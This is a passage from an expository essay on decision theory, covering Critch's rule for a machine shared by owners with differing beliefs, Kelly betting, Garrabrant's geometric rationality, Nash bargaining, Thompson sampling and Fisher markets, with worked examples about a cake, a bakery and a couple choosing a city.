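The regret bound is a definite number that holds after every round, such as 4.6 for a hundred equal bettors, while the logical induction criterion guarantees only that no efficient trader exploits the market in the long run. Both proofs rely on a limit to winnings. Kelly bettors can't win more than all the money in the market, and the logical inductor sets its prices so that all its traders combined can gain at most a dollar. But regret compares the market's forecasts with a bettor's, so it is undefined for a trader that makes no forecasts. Exploitation is still defined for such a trader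 because it depends only on what the trader buys and sells.

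## A machine with two owners who disagree about the facts

Partners in a real project usually disagree about what will happen and also want different things. Kelly bettors differ only in the first way, since they all want money, and the members of Harsanyi's group differ only in the second, since they must agree on the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, asks how a machine should act if two partners who differ in both ways own it together. Critch proves that the machine must give more and more weight to the wishes of whichever owner better predicts what it observes.

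Critch hoped to make it easier for rivals, such as two countries, to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. A couple with a household robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the owners' agreement misses a change that would help one of them without hurting the other, one of them may back out unnecessarily. He therefore looks for policies that are Pareto optimal when each owner judges them in advance by their own beliefs.

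### The model

At each step i, the machine receives an observation oᵢ and then takes an action aᵢ. A policy π gives the probability of each action after every possible history of observations and actions.

One owner, Alice, has a probability distribution P₁ and a utility function U₁. P₁ covers how the world starts out, how it responds to the machine's actions and what the machine will observe in each state of the world. U₁ gives a number to every complete history of the world. The other, Bob, has his own P₂ and U₂. Each owner's description is a partially observable Markov decision process. The two descriptions must share the machine's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps, but Alice and Bob may disagree about what states the world can be in.

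E₁[U₁; π] is the utility Alice expects, by her own probabilities, if the machine follows π. E₂[U₂; π] is the same for Bob.

Critch assumes that the owners know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that each has already learned as much from the other as they want to. He also lets the machine choose a policy at random before it starts and then keep to it.

Under these assumptions, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and adding up to 1, for which it maximizes

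w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π].

This follows from plotting each policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because the machine can mix policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents. At any point on the shape's upper right edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

(Critch counts a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both owners. Under the usual, stricter definition, the lemma needs a small repair when one weight is zero, because the machine could then waste things that only the owner with no weight cares about.)

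### Why the weights have to move

The weighted sum looks like Harsanyi's, but each expectation in it uses a different owner's probabilities. This makes a difference as soon as the machine observes something. Let o be its first observation. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over every possible o, of P₁(o) times the utility she would expect after o. Bob's breaks up in the same way, so the quantity to maximize is the sum over o of

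w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o; π] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o; π].

The machine can decide separately what to do after each observation, so it must maximize this expression for the o it sees. Alice's utility now has the weight w₁P₁(o) instead of w₁, and Bob's has w₂P₂(o) instead of w₂. After any history, an owner's weight is their starting weight times the probability they assigned to all the observations so far, taking the machine's actions as given.

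This is Critch's theorem, and it holds for any number of owners. If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, they change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, and so exactly as money moves between Kelly bettors.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, which doesn't change the machine's choices. Both expectations also use the same probabilities, so the machine maximizes the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's formula.

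### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Their robot will either give all of it to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, regardless of the cake's color. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance of red and a 90% chance of green.

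Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect 90% of 30, which is 27. If the robot always cut the cake in half, they would each get 20.

No fixed weighting can produce this policy. Let Alice's utility have weight r and Bob's have weight 1 − r. Giving Alice the cake then scores 30r, cutting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the tint, the robot gives the cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, cuts it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3.

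The robot could let the tint decide only when two options tie. When r is exactly 1/3, cutting the cake scores the same as giving it all to Bob, but Alice would still never get more than half a cake, so she could not expect more than 20. Bob is in the same position when r is 2/3. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them with less than 27.

With Critch's rule and equal starting weights, a red tint leaves Alice with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Bob with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Giving Alice the cake now scores 13.5, cutting it 10 and giving it to Bob 1.5, so Alice gets it. Other starting weights produce other bargains:

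| Alice's starting weight | If the cake looks red | If it looks green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| over 95% | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the cake to a bet on trivia. If two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, the year matters to whoever is holding the money, even though it affects nothing else either bettor does. Critch and Russell expect that contracts between people with different beliefs will often contain such hidden bets, and suggest that making the bets explicit could help the parties reach a deal.

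### Facts tied to values

Whether the robot is an expected-utility maximizer depends on what its utility function can refer to. If the function must be a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, the robot is not an expected-utility maximizer, whatever probabilities it uses. A robot that maximized such a sum would have no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one once it had seen the tint.

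Critch nevertheless proves his theorem by constructing a single decision problem that the robot solves perfectly. The problem includes a hidden variable B, which equals 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂. If B is 1, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the correct one, and if B is 2, the same is true of Bob's beliefs and utility function. The robot never sees B, but its observations are evidence about B.

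In this invented world, the expected utility of a policy is w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π], the same sum as before. The changing weights are the robot's probabilities for B. The robot therefore satisfies the usual axioms, provided its outcomes include the value of B. It also has no reason to abandon its plan halfway, because a plan that is optimal for a single decision problem remains optimal as observations come in.

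A red tint makes the robot act as if Alice's wishes were probably the right ones, even though a tint is no evidence about what anyone ought to want. Critch calls B a fiction and grants that many would consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. He also speculates that if a person combined several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, the shifting weights might feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral question. On this reading, Alice and Bob are subagents of one person.

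B is unnecessary if the robot's utility can depend on the tint. For example, a robot could consider both tints equally likely, value Alice's enjoyment of a red cake nine times as much as Bob's, and do the reverse for a green cake. It would behave exactly like Critch's robot with equal starting weights, but it would care about the tint, which matters to neither owner.

Economists had already found that if a group maximizes expected utility and respects every unanimous preference, but its members disagree about probabilities, one of them must be a dictator. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) attributes this result to Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979 and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s. Critch's robot avoids the need for a dictator because its utility depends on B, or on the tint, as well as on who gets the cake.

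Mongin thought the problem was the unanimity itself. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) discusses his notion of "spurious unanimity", in which people with different values and different beliefs favour the same option for incompatible reasons. Alice and Bob's bet is an example. They expect a total of 54 from it, but it always yields 30, while cutting the cake always yields 40. If both gave a red tint the same probability p, Alice would prefer the bet to an even split only if p were above 2/3, and Bob only if p were below 1/3, so no shared belief could lead both to prefer the bet.

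I think this is a strong reason not to treat the theorem as advice, and Critch doesn't treat it that way either. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said the result describes what Pareto optimality leads to when the parties judge a plan in advance, and that he expects many of the consequences to be bad.

### What the loser sees

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on a simulated robot crossing a frozen lake, laid out as a grid. The robot's two owners want it to reach different goals. The first believes that every move succeeds, while the second believes that each move has a 20% chance of sliding the robot onto a wrong square.

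In the first run, moves always succeeded. The robot set off towards the second owner's goal. Each move multiplied the second owner's weight by 0.8 and left the first owner's unchanged, so after eight moves the second owner's weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting value. The robot then turned and went to the first owner's goal.

In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move went wrong. The first owner had given that outcome a probability of zero, so her weight fell to zero. No later observation could restore it, because any number times zero is zero.

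Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing owner would rate the deal at each point, by simulating 100 continuations under that owner's beliefs. In the first run, the second owner's expectations held up until the robot turned, then dropped sharply. Such an owner may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise note that hidden bets help a contract only if the parties are still willing to honour it once they know who has lost.

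### Influence is not money

A version of the same rule appeared in economics more than a decade earlier. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied how traders with different beliefs share goods over time. Their other paper from that year, *The Market Organism*, starts from a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated with that trader's own beliefs, as in Critch's lemma. In a Pareto optimal division of the goods, each trader's starting weight is in effect multiplied by the probability she gave to events so far, and by a factor for her patience. A sufficiently patient trader can therefore outlast a better forecaster.

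If the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, each one's share of the goods equals her current weight. Her weight is then her wealth, and the market is the Kelly market again. Critch's theorem also covers machines whose actions change the world and owners with any utility functions, so an owner's weight may not correspond to a share of anything. In the cake example, Alice gets half the cake whether her final weight is 40% or 60%.

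Abram Demski, who had argued that Kelly betting makes sense mainly for people with logarithmic utility, was puzzled by this. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, he applies Critch's theorem to a coalition of agents who choose a joint policy for themselves instead of building a machine. Their weights follow Bayes' rule, so the members behave as if they were betting their influence by Kelly's rule. But their utility is rarely logarithmic in influence. A small change in influence usually has no effect unless it crosses a tipping point where the coalition's decision flips. A selfish member should therefore ignore small bets and care a lot about those tipping points, which play no part in Kelly's rule.

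In the cake example, suppose Alice starts with 60% of the influence. The average of the owners' beliefs, weighted by influence, prices a bet on red at 58 cents. Under Kelly's rule, Alice ends up with 93% of the influence if the cake looks red and 14% if it looks green. She gets the whole cake in the first case and nothing in the second, so she expects 27. If she could choose her own stake at that price, she would bet less. She could aim for 70% of the influence after red, which would leave her with 46% after green. She would then get the whole cake if it looked red and half if it looked green, and she would expect 29.

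Demski concludes that the members must be betting for the common good. The bets make little sense individually, but together they keep the coalition Pareto optimal.

That conclusion needs a qualification, which Demski accepted when a reader pressed him. The owners accept or reject a whole policy in advance, rather than placing bets one at a time at a market price, and a selfish owner can happily accept a policy worth 27 to her instead of 20. Alice's smaller bet would be even better for her, but Bob would expect only 18 from it, less than from an even split, so he has no reason to offer her those terms.

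The theorem therefore requires neither logarithmic utility nor goodwill. But its justification applies to the agreement as a whole, so one cannot derive the Kelly stakes by asking what each owner would want to bet separately.

### Outside options, secrets and lies

Critch does not consider Pareto optimality enough for a good agreement. A robot that always gives Alice the cake is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to share that robot. The theorem does not account for the alternative each owner has if negotiations fail.

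Suppose Alice could get 28 elsewhere and Bob could get 20. She would turn down the policy that gives each of them 27, and he would turn down the one that gives her 29 and him 18. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss would give her an expected 28 and him 22.5. If Alice's starting weight is 9/11 (about 82%), both policies are optimal, and the rule does not determine how to mix them. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly to remove such ties.

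The problem is harder when one owner has private information. If Alice knows that Bob has already seen the cake, she should treat his opinion as evidence instead of betting against it. She might even give up some of her weight in return for what he knows. One of Critch's ideas is to have each owner state their beliefs as a function of the other's, then look for a pair of beliefs that satisfies both functions, but there may be several such pairs.

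In the interview with Filan, Critch used the podcast itself as an example. Suppose the host knows that the recording software violates people's privacy, and the guest doesn't know this. Both may be glad to go ahead, but the guest has in effect lost a bet he didn't know he was making. Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, because letting people bet on their false beliefs makes them more willing to sign up but leaves them worse off later. He would like the owners to share information first, but his model doesn't include that step.

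A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer deal even when another deal would make someone better off and no one worse off.

The owners may also lie, and the rule can encourage them to. Another of the reviewers thought it would discourage lying, because an owner gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is honest, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. After a red tint, she has 83% of the weight and gets the whole cake. After a green tint, she has 36%, just enough for half. By her real beliefs she expects 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Lying lowers her weight after a red tint, where she had more than she needed, and raises it after a green tint, where the increase gets her half the cake.

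Later work has made some progress on honesty about preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that first watches several people choose among options with different payoffs, and then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. A person might deliberately choose a worse option to mislead the robot, but would receive a lower payoff from that choice. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work, each does best by showing their true preferences, whatever the others do.

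Neither result solves Alice's problem, which is about beliefs. Some betting schemes reward honest forecasts even when participants disagree, such as the one in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026). But a participant in that scheme cares only about the payoff from the bets, whereas Alice also cares about what the robot will do with her answer.

### Where logical induction comes in

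Critch's proof uses basic geometry and Bayes' rule, not logical induction. He mentions logical inductors once, in discussing the last of his open problems, which he considers the hardest. The problem is that his model sharply separates the machine from the world, which is unrealistic if someone in that world can copy or simulate the machine. Few theorems cover how a machine should act when it is part of the world it reasons about. Critch suggests that logical inductors' ability to reason about themselves might be extended to help with sequences of decisions. Neither of his later papers with Russell cites logical induction, and Demski's argument does not use it.

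In the interview, Critch gave a more basic reason for his interest. His model treats the owners as perfect Bayesians, which would take infinite computation, so it excludes logical uncertainty. He called this a major shortcoming of the framework and said little follow-up work had appeared.

If the cake's tint depended on the 87,653rd digit of π, perfect Bayesians who knew this would already know the tint and have nothing to bet on. Real owners could still disagree about the tint, and one of them might calculate the digit before the cake arrived. Critch's rule changes the weights only when the machine observes something, so it has no step for an owner whose probabilities change between observations.

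## Garrabrant's geometric rationality and the case against independence

Critch's rule specifies how a machine should change its owners' weights as evidence comes in, but not what the initial weights should be. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) proposed a way to combine the wishes of several parties that also settles many choices of initial weights. Over eight posts, he argues that an agent composed of several parties should often multiply their utilities where the standard theory adds them. Such an agent violates the independence axiom, which he rejects.

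Garrabrant had earlier conjectured in private that some class of "nice" agents would bet their influence by Kelly's rule. Demski's argument that coalition members bet this way was a response to that conjecture, as *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* recounts.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Suppose a ticket pays $16 with probability 3/4 and $1 with probability 1/4. Its ordinary expected value is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 1, or $12.25. The geometric expectation uses the probabilities as exponents and multiplies, which gives 16^0.75 × 1^0.25, or $8. For amounts x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

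G[x] = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ = e^(E[ln x]).

The geometric expectation never exceeds the ordinary average. It is zero if any possible amount is zero, and it has no sensible value if any amount is negative.

The right-hand side shows that maximizing the geometric expectation is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm, so Kelly bettors maximize the geometric expectation of their wealth. Garrabrant prefers the product because its unit is dollars, while the expected logarithm is in log-dollars, which have no clear meaning.

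### Not knowing who you are

A Kelly bettor who is unsure how a coin will land maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. Garrabrant combines different parties' values in the same way, by maximizing the geometric expectation of utility when one is unsure which party one is.

Ann and Ben still own their bakery. Expanding is worth 1 to her and 0 to him, selling is the reverse, and carrying on is worth 0.6 to each. Someone who had to choose without knowing whether they were Ann or Ben would carry on if they maximized either the average of the two utilities, as a utilitarian would, or the lower of the two, which Garrabrant calls egalitarianism.

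Both methods depend on the scale of each person's utilities, which is arbitrary. If we measure Ben's utilities in units a tenth as large, selling is worth 10 to him and carrying on is worth 6. The utilitarian now sells, since selling totals 10 and carrying on totals 6.6. The egalitarian now prefers a lottery with an 84% chance of expanding and a 16% chance of carrying on, which gives each partner an expected 0.94. Garrabrant illustrates the problem with Cookie Monster and Oscar the Grouch. Cookie Monster gets so much utility from each cookie that his utility outweighs everyone else's in any sum. Oscar's utility hardly rises whatever anyone does, so raising the minimum means working for him alone.

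Carrying on has the highest product of the two utilities under both scales, because the new units multiply every product by ten. Choosing the option with the highest product is Nash bargaining, which John Nash derived from axioms in 1950. If the chooser is equally likely to be Ann or Ben, the geometric expectation of the chooser's utility is the square root of the product, so Nash bargaining maximizes it. If the chooser is more likely to be one of them, each person's utility is raised to the power of their probability, so the more likely person counts for more.

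Garrabrant also shows that if the parties can use lotteries and can all get more than zero at once, their utilities can always be rescaled so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree on the Nash outcome. On this scale, everybody gets exactly 1 from that outcome. Near 1, the logarithm rises at the same rate as the number itself, so if some option raised the average utility, a lottery with a small chance of that option would raise the average logarithm, which the Nash outcome already maximizes. An option that gave someone more than 1 and nobody less would also raise the average utility, so the egalitarian can't improve on the Nash outcome either.

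Nash bargaining therefore needs no common scale for the parties' utilities, but it needs a weight and a zero point for each party. The zero point is the utility that party would have without an agreement.

### Where the ordinary average stays

Garrabrant doesn't replace every average. If a lottery L gives Ann and Ben expected utilities E[u_A] and E[u_B], and their weights are w_A and w_B, the group's value for L is

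E[u_A]^w_A × E[u_B]^w_B.

Each person's expected utility is an ordinary expectation over their own uncertainty about events, and only the averaging across people is geometric. A person may accept a heavy loss in one possible future for a larger gain in another, but making one person lose heavily so that another gains more would count as exploitation.

It is not obvious where to put this boundary, even for one person. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who puts two thirds of the weight on the wish to save the world and one third on the wish to play video games. The person might be in any of five worlds, and an hour's work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If the wish to play is one party with an interest in all five worlds, Nash bargaining assigns the games to the worlds where work does the least good. But someone working in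 world 5 gets no pleasure from games in world 1, so Garrabrant splits the wish to play into five parties, one for each world, each with a fifteenth of the weight.

| World | Time spent working, if the wish to play is one party | Time spent working, if it is five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

When Kelly bettors split into smaller bettors, their total bet stays the same. Here the split keeps the total weight of the wish to play the same but changes the plan in four of the five worlds. Garrabrant offers no general rule for drawing the boundary. If the groups are too large, a single utility monster can take over, and if they are too small, the agent spreads its effort over everything and never really maximizes anything.

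### Thompson sampling

The statistician William Thompson published a method for learning by trial and error in 1933. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) write in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* that it is now among the most widely used algorithms for choosing between options with unknown rewards, but that exactly how it balances earning rewards against gathering information had remained a mystery.

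Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that the forest path is the best way to work and a 30% chance that the road is. Under Thompson sampling, she picks one of these hypotheses at random each morning, according to their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. So on the first morning she takes the path with probability 70%.

Garrabrant derives this from the geometric expectation. If she takes the path with probability q, her chance of making the best choice is q under the first hypothesis and 1 − q under the second. The ordinary average, 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), is highest when she always takes the path. The geometric expectation, q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3, is highest when q is 0.7.

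The randomness helps her learn. Suppose she also gives a high probability to a hypothesis that is true in every respect except that it has wolves eating anyone who takes the path. If she always maximizes her expected reward, she will avoid the path forever and never find out that there are no wolves. She could experiment at random on a fixed share of days, but then she would waste those days for the rest of her life. She could experiment less and less, with probability 1/t on day t. But if the wolves supposedly come only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there is at least a 29% chance that she never experiments on any of those days. With Thompson sampling, she goes on trying the path for as long as she takes other hypotheses seriously. Garrabrant argues that if the truth is among her hypotheses, her probability of acting on it approaches 1. (In this model, being eaten is merely a bad day.)

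The method can also do very badly. One reader imagined a suitcase with a six-digit lock, where a correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and declining to guess earns 9. If each possible code is a separate hypothesis, Thompson sampling always guesses, because under every hypothesis some guess earns 10, and it averages barely more than 1. If "the code could be anything" is a single hypothesis, it declines and earns 9. The result depends on which uncertainty goes inside a hypothesis, which is the boundary problem again.

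Garrabrant replied that one could bargain directly over the rewards expected under each hypothesis, but would then need a zero point for rewards. Thompson sampling already has a zero point, because the probability of making the best choice can't be negative.

### Merging opinions that cover different questions

For beliefs alone, the geometric expectation mostly gives familiar answers. Consider someone who uses her old beliefs to calculate the geometric expectation of the probability that her new beliefs assign to the true world, and chooses the new beliefs that maximize it. With no new evidence, she keeps her old beliefs. If she must become certain of something she has observed, she updates by Bayes' rule, at least in the limit as her certainty approaches 100%. If she maximized the ordinary average instead, she would put all her belief in the single most likely world.

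Garrabrant finds a real use for the method when hypotheses have opinions on only some questions. Three candidates are running for mayor. One forecaster gives Ruiz 50%, Chen 30% and Patel 20%. Another gives Ruiz 20% and has no view on the other two. With equal weights, the merged forecast maximizes

r^0.35 × c^0.15 × p^0.10 × (c + p)^0.40,

where r, c and p are the three candidates' probabilities. The last factor comes from the second forecaster, who gives 80% to "Chen or Patel" and does not divide it. The answer is 35% for Ruiz, the average of the two forecasts, and 39% for Chen and 26% for Patel, which keeps the first forecaster's ratio of three to two. If both forecasters had covered all three candidates, the method would have given a linear pool, the plain weighted average. (A logarithmic pool instead multiplies the forecasts themselves.)

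Sometimes the answer is incomplete. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives a 60% chance of wind, the merged forecast keeps both numbers but allows any probability from 0% to 30% for rain and wind together. If we then learn that rain and wind are independent, the same kind of maximization gives 18%.

This is the closest the sequence comes to the specialized traders of logical induction, which can also act on one question while ignoring the rest. But a partial hypothesis still needs a probability for each answer it distinguishes, and some traders have no probabilities. Garrabrant also gives no rule for updating a hypothesis's weight on evidence about something it doesn't cover, whereas the logical inductor's algorithm limits every trader's losses in the same way, whatever it trades.

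Garrabrant doesn't credit logical induction for any of this. He never mentions it in his posts on bargaining, exploration, merging beliefs and the independence axiom, although he is the first author of the logical induction paper. The techniques he lists as examples are Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, arguably, Bayesian updating, all at least sixty years older than that paper.

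### A coin toss better than either side

Suppose Ann and Ben can no longer carry on as they are. Expanding is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, selling is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. If they expand with probability p and sell otherwise, the group's value is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0 if they are certain to expand or certain to sell, and 0.5 if they toss a fair coin to decide. The group is therefore indifferent between expanding and selling but strictly prefers the coin toss to either.

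This violates the independence axiom. Since the group is indifferent between expanding and selling, the axiom requires it to remain indifferent when each option is mixed half and half with selling. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just selling, but the group is not indifferent between them. The other three axioms still hold, because every lottery has a value and the value changes continuously with the probabilities.

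Kelly betting doesn't have this consequence, although it also maximizes a geometric expectation. A Kelly bettor takes the logarithm of her wealth in each outcome and then averages, so the value of a fifty-fifty mix of two lotteries is halfway between their values. Nash bargaining averages each party's utility over outcomes before taking the logarithm, so a mix that evens out the parties' prospects can have a higher value than any of the lotteries in it.

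Garrabrant argues against the independence axiom in a post called *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, where VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern. He calls preferences over lotteries geometrically rational if they follow the formula above for some set of utility functions and weights. An expected-utility maximizer meets this definition as a group with one member, so geometric rationality is a weaker requirement than VNM rationality.

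His example is a married couple deciding where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a wonderful job in California, which she likes about as much as Boston. They decide that if the job falls through, they will move to Atlanta, since he already has so much to look forward to. The post gives no utilities, but these would fit:

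| Plan | Her utility | His utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California with the job, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |
| California with the job, otherwise Boston | 2 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Adding the same 80% chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's choice between them.

A bookie might hope to profit from this by waiting until the job has fallen through and then offering to swap Atlanta for Boston for a penny. The couple would pay if they compared only the two cities. Garrabrant's couple refuses, because they chose Atlanta as part of a whole plan in which he had the better prospects. Decision theorists call it updateless to stick to the plan one would have chosen before learning how things turned out.

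Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat her own conflicting desires the same way. Richard Ngo later used the argument in his model of agents as coalitions.

### Fairness, and what counts as an outcome

The bakery example repeats Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates the objection with the same utilities. It also arrives at the coin toss through a different procedure, which picks one person at random and carries out that person's favourite policy. This amounts to Thompson sampling with people in place of hypotheses.

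Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people should meet a higher standard of rationality when acting for others than in their private affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts Amartya Sen's reply that he did not believe a higher standard meant satisfying the independence axiom. The exchange didn't settle much, because the dispute was about what rationality requires of a group.

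A more useful reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing may bother Ben less if he had a fair chance, and Ann may enjoy winning more. Then "the bakery expands after a fair toss" is better for both than "the bakery expands because someone said so", and a group that obeys the axioms can prefer the toss. Likewise, the couple could treat "Atlanta after losing the California job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes with different utilities. Critch's robot could distinguish outcomes by the tint of the cake in the same way.

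We can keep the independence axiom by letting an outcome include everything that might have happened instead, but then almost any choice will satisfy the axiom.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, suggests separating the two ideas by supposing that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret, so that Ann and Ben learn only the decision and can't take comfort from the procedure. In that case, Peitler sees no reason to prefer the toss. An arbitrator who considers both options equally good may still toss a coin to break the tie, and a biased arbitrator perhaps should, but neither case requires the toss to be better than both options. On this view, fairness means equal consideration, which doesn't require equal prospects. The American Arbitration Association says its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

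The secret toss removes the comfort, but Ann and Ben still have to agree to the arrangement beforehand. If Ben knows the arbitrator will choose expansion, he expects to get nothing and has no reason to take part. If he knows there will be a toss, secret or not, he expects 0.5. Peitler's theory seems to me the better account of what an impartial judge should value, but it gives less guidance on what two parties would agree to.

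Peitler's alternative to Nash bargaining is relative utilitarianism, which scales each party's utilities from 0 for no agreement to 1 for that party's best option, then adds them. With only expanding and selling available, the two options tie at 1. If selling gave Ann 0.1 instead of nothing, relative utilitarianism would select selling for certain. Nash bargaining would still give expansion a 44% chance, so it randomizes even when the two totals differ.

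Relative utilitarianism has its own oddity, which is that adding an option one partner likes can leave her worse off. Suppose carrying on is available again and is worth 0.6 to each partner. It wins with 1.2, against 1.1 for selling and 1 for expanding. Then a chain offers to franchise the bakery, which would be worth 2 to Ann and nothing to Ben. Ann's other utilities now count for half as much, so carrying on scores 0.9, the franchise 1 and selling 1.05. The partners therefore sell, and Ann gets 0.1 instead of 0.6. Under Nash bargaining, the offer would raise her expected utility from 0.6 to 1, because the partners would accept it with 47% probability and otherwise sell.

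Peitler proves that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. No rule can simultaneously satisfy all the usual requirements, ignore the scale of utilities, gain nothing from randomization, and be unaffected by removing options it didn't choose.

### The loser wants another toss

Suppose the coin lands on expansion. Ben now has nothing, so the group's value for going ahead is 0, while a new toss would be worth 0.5. If the partners reapply the formula after each toss, they will keep tossing. If a broker charged a tenth of the bakery's remaining value for each toss, less than a tenth of the original value would be left after 22 tosses.

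The group therefore has to remember that it has already tossed the coin. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a single treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she refuses because he has had his chance. She is consistent, but her preferences depend on a risk that is now in the past. She can also enforce the result. Ben has nobody to do that and would still gain from a second toss, so he needs a contract or a sense of honour to keep him to the first.

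The couple wouldn't need to remember their plan if they settled on weights in advance. Dividing her utilities by 2.2 and his by 5, so that each gets 1 from their chosen plan, gives Atlanta a total of 1.56 and Boston 1.31. A couple that maximized this sum would still choose Atlanta after losing the job. For this one problem, they could act as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Ann and Ben can't, because every weighted sum that makes the toss optimal also makes expanding and selling just as good.

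Garrabrant also applies the policy to plans the couple never made. If the job disappears overnight, before they have considered what to do without it, they should ask what they would have agreed on earlier. With the utilities above, the answer depends on how much earlier. They would have chosen Atlanta as their fallback when the job had more than a 20% chance, but Boston when its chance was only 10%.

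If he could pay her to move to Boston, both might prefer that to a bargain about cities. Garrabrant agrees that parties who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the total and then divide it, and the argument for randomizing is for cases where they can't.

### Where zero is

Adding a constant to all of Ann's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, but it can change the bargain. Suppose failing to agree would be 1 unit worse for her than we assumed. Measured from this new zero, expanding is worth 2 to her and selling is worth 1. If the partners expand with probability p, the product of their expected utilities is (1 + p)(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0. They now sell for certain instead of preferring a coin toss. Ben gets everything he wants because Ann has more to lose if they fail to agree, which gives him a reason to threaten her.

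If both zeros are very low, the toss is barely better than either option. When each zero is lowered by 100, the advantage is only about a thousandth of one percent, and the group behaves almost like one that adds utilities. Garrabrant uses this to explain why a small donor to a large cause might reasonably maximize the expected amount given, without the caution of Kelly betting, provided her decisions aren't correlated with those of many other donors.

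Two businesses usually know what happens if negotiations fail, but it is much harder to say how well a person's wish to play video games would be satisfied without an agreement with the rest of her. Garrabrant suggests starting from some default world that everyone could improve on together, and admits at the end of the sequence that he doesn't know where the zero points come from. Without them, the formula can't be used to decide whether the partners should toss a coin.

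### A market that multiplies

In a Fisher market, the zero point and the weights are both given. The market has a fixed supply of divisible goods and buyers with fixed budgets who have no use for leftover money. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) defines the market's equilibrium as a set of prices at which every buyer gets the best bundle she can afford and every good with a positive price sells out exactly.

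In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that such a market maximizes the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. *Matching Markets* (2021) gives the theorem for linear utilities, where each unit of a good always adds the same amount of utility. So each buyer can look after her own interests, and the prices lead to the Nash outcome without bargaining, with budgets as weights and owning nothing as the zero point.

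Suppose Ann has $75 and Ben has $25, and a crate of apples and a crate of pears are for sale. The apples are worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and the pears are worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben. At equilibrium the apples cost $66.67 and the pears cost $33.33. Ann buys all the apples and a quarter of the pears, and Ben buys the rest of the pears. Ann's utility is 2.25 and Ben's is 1.5.

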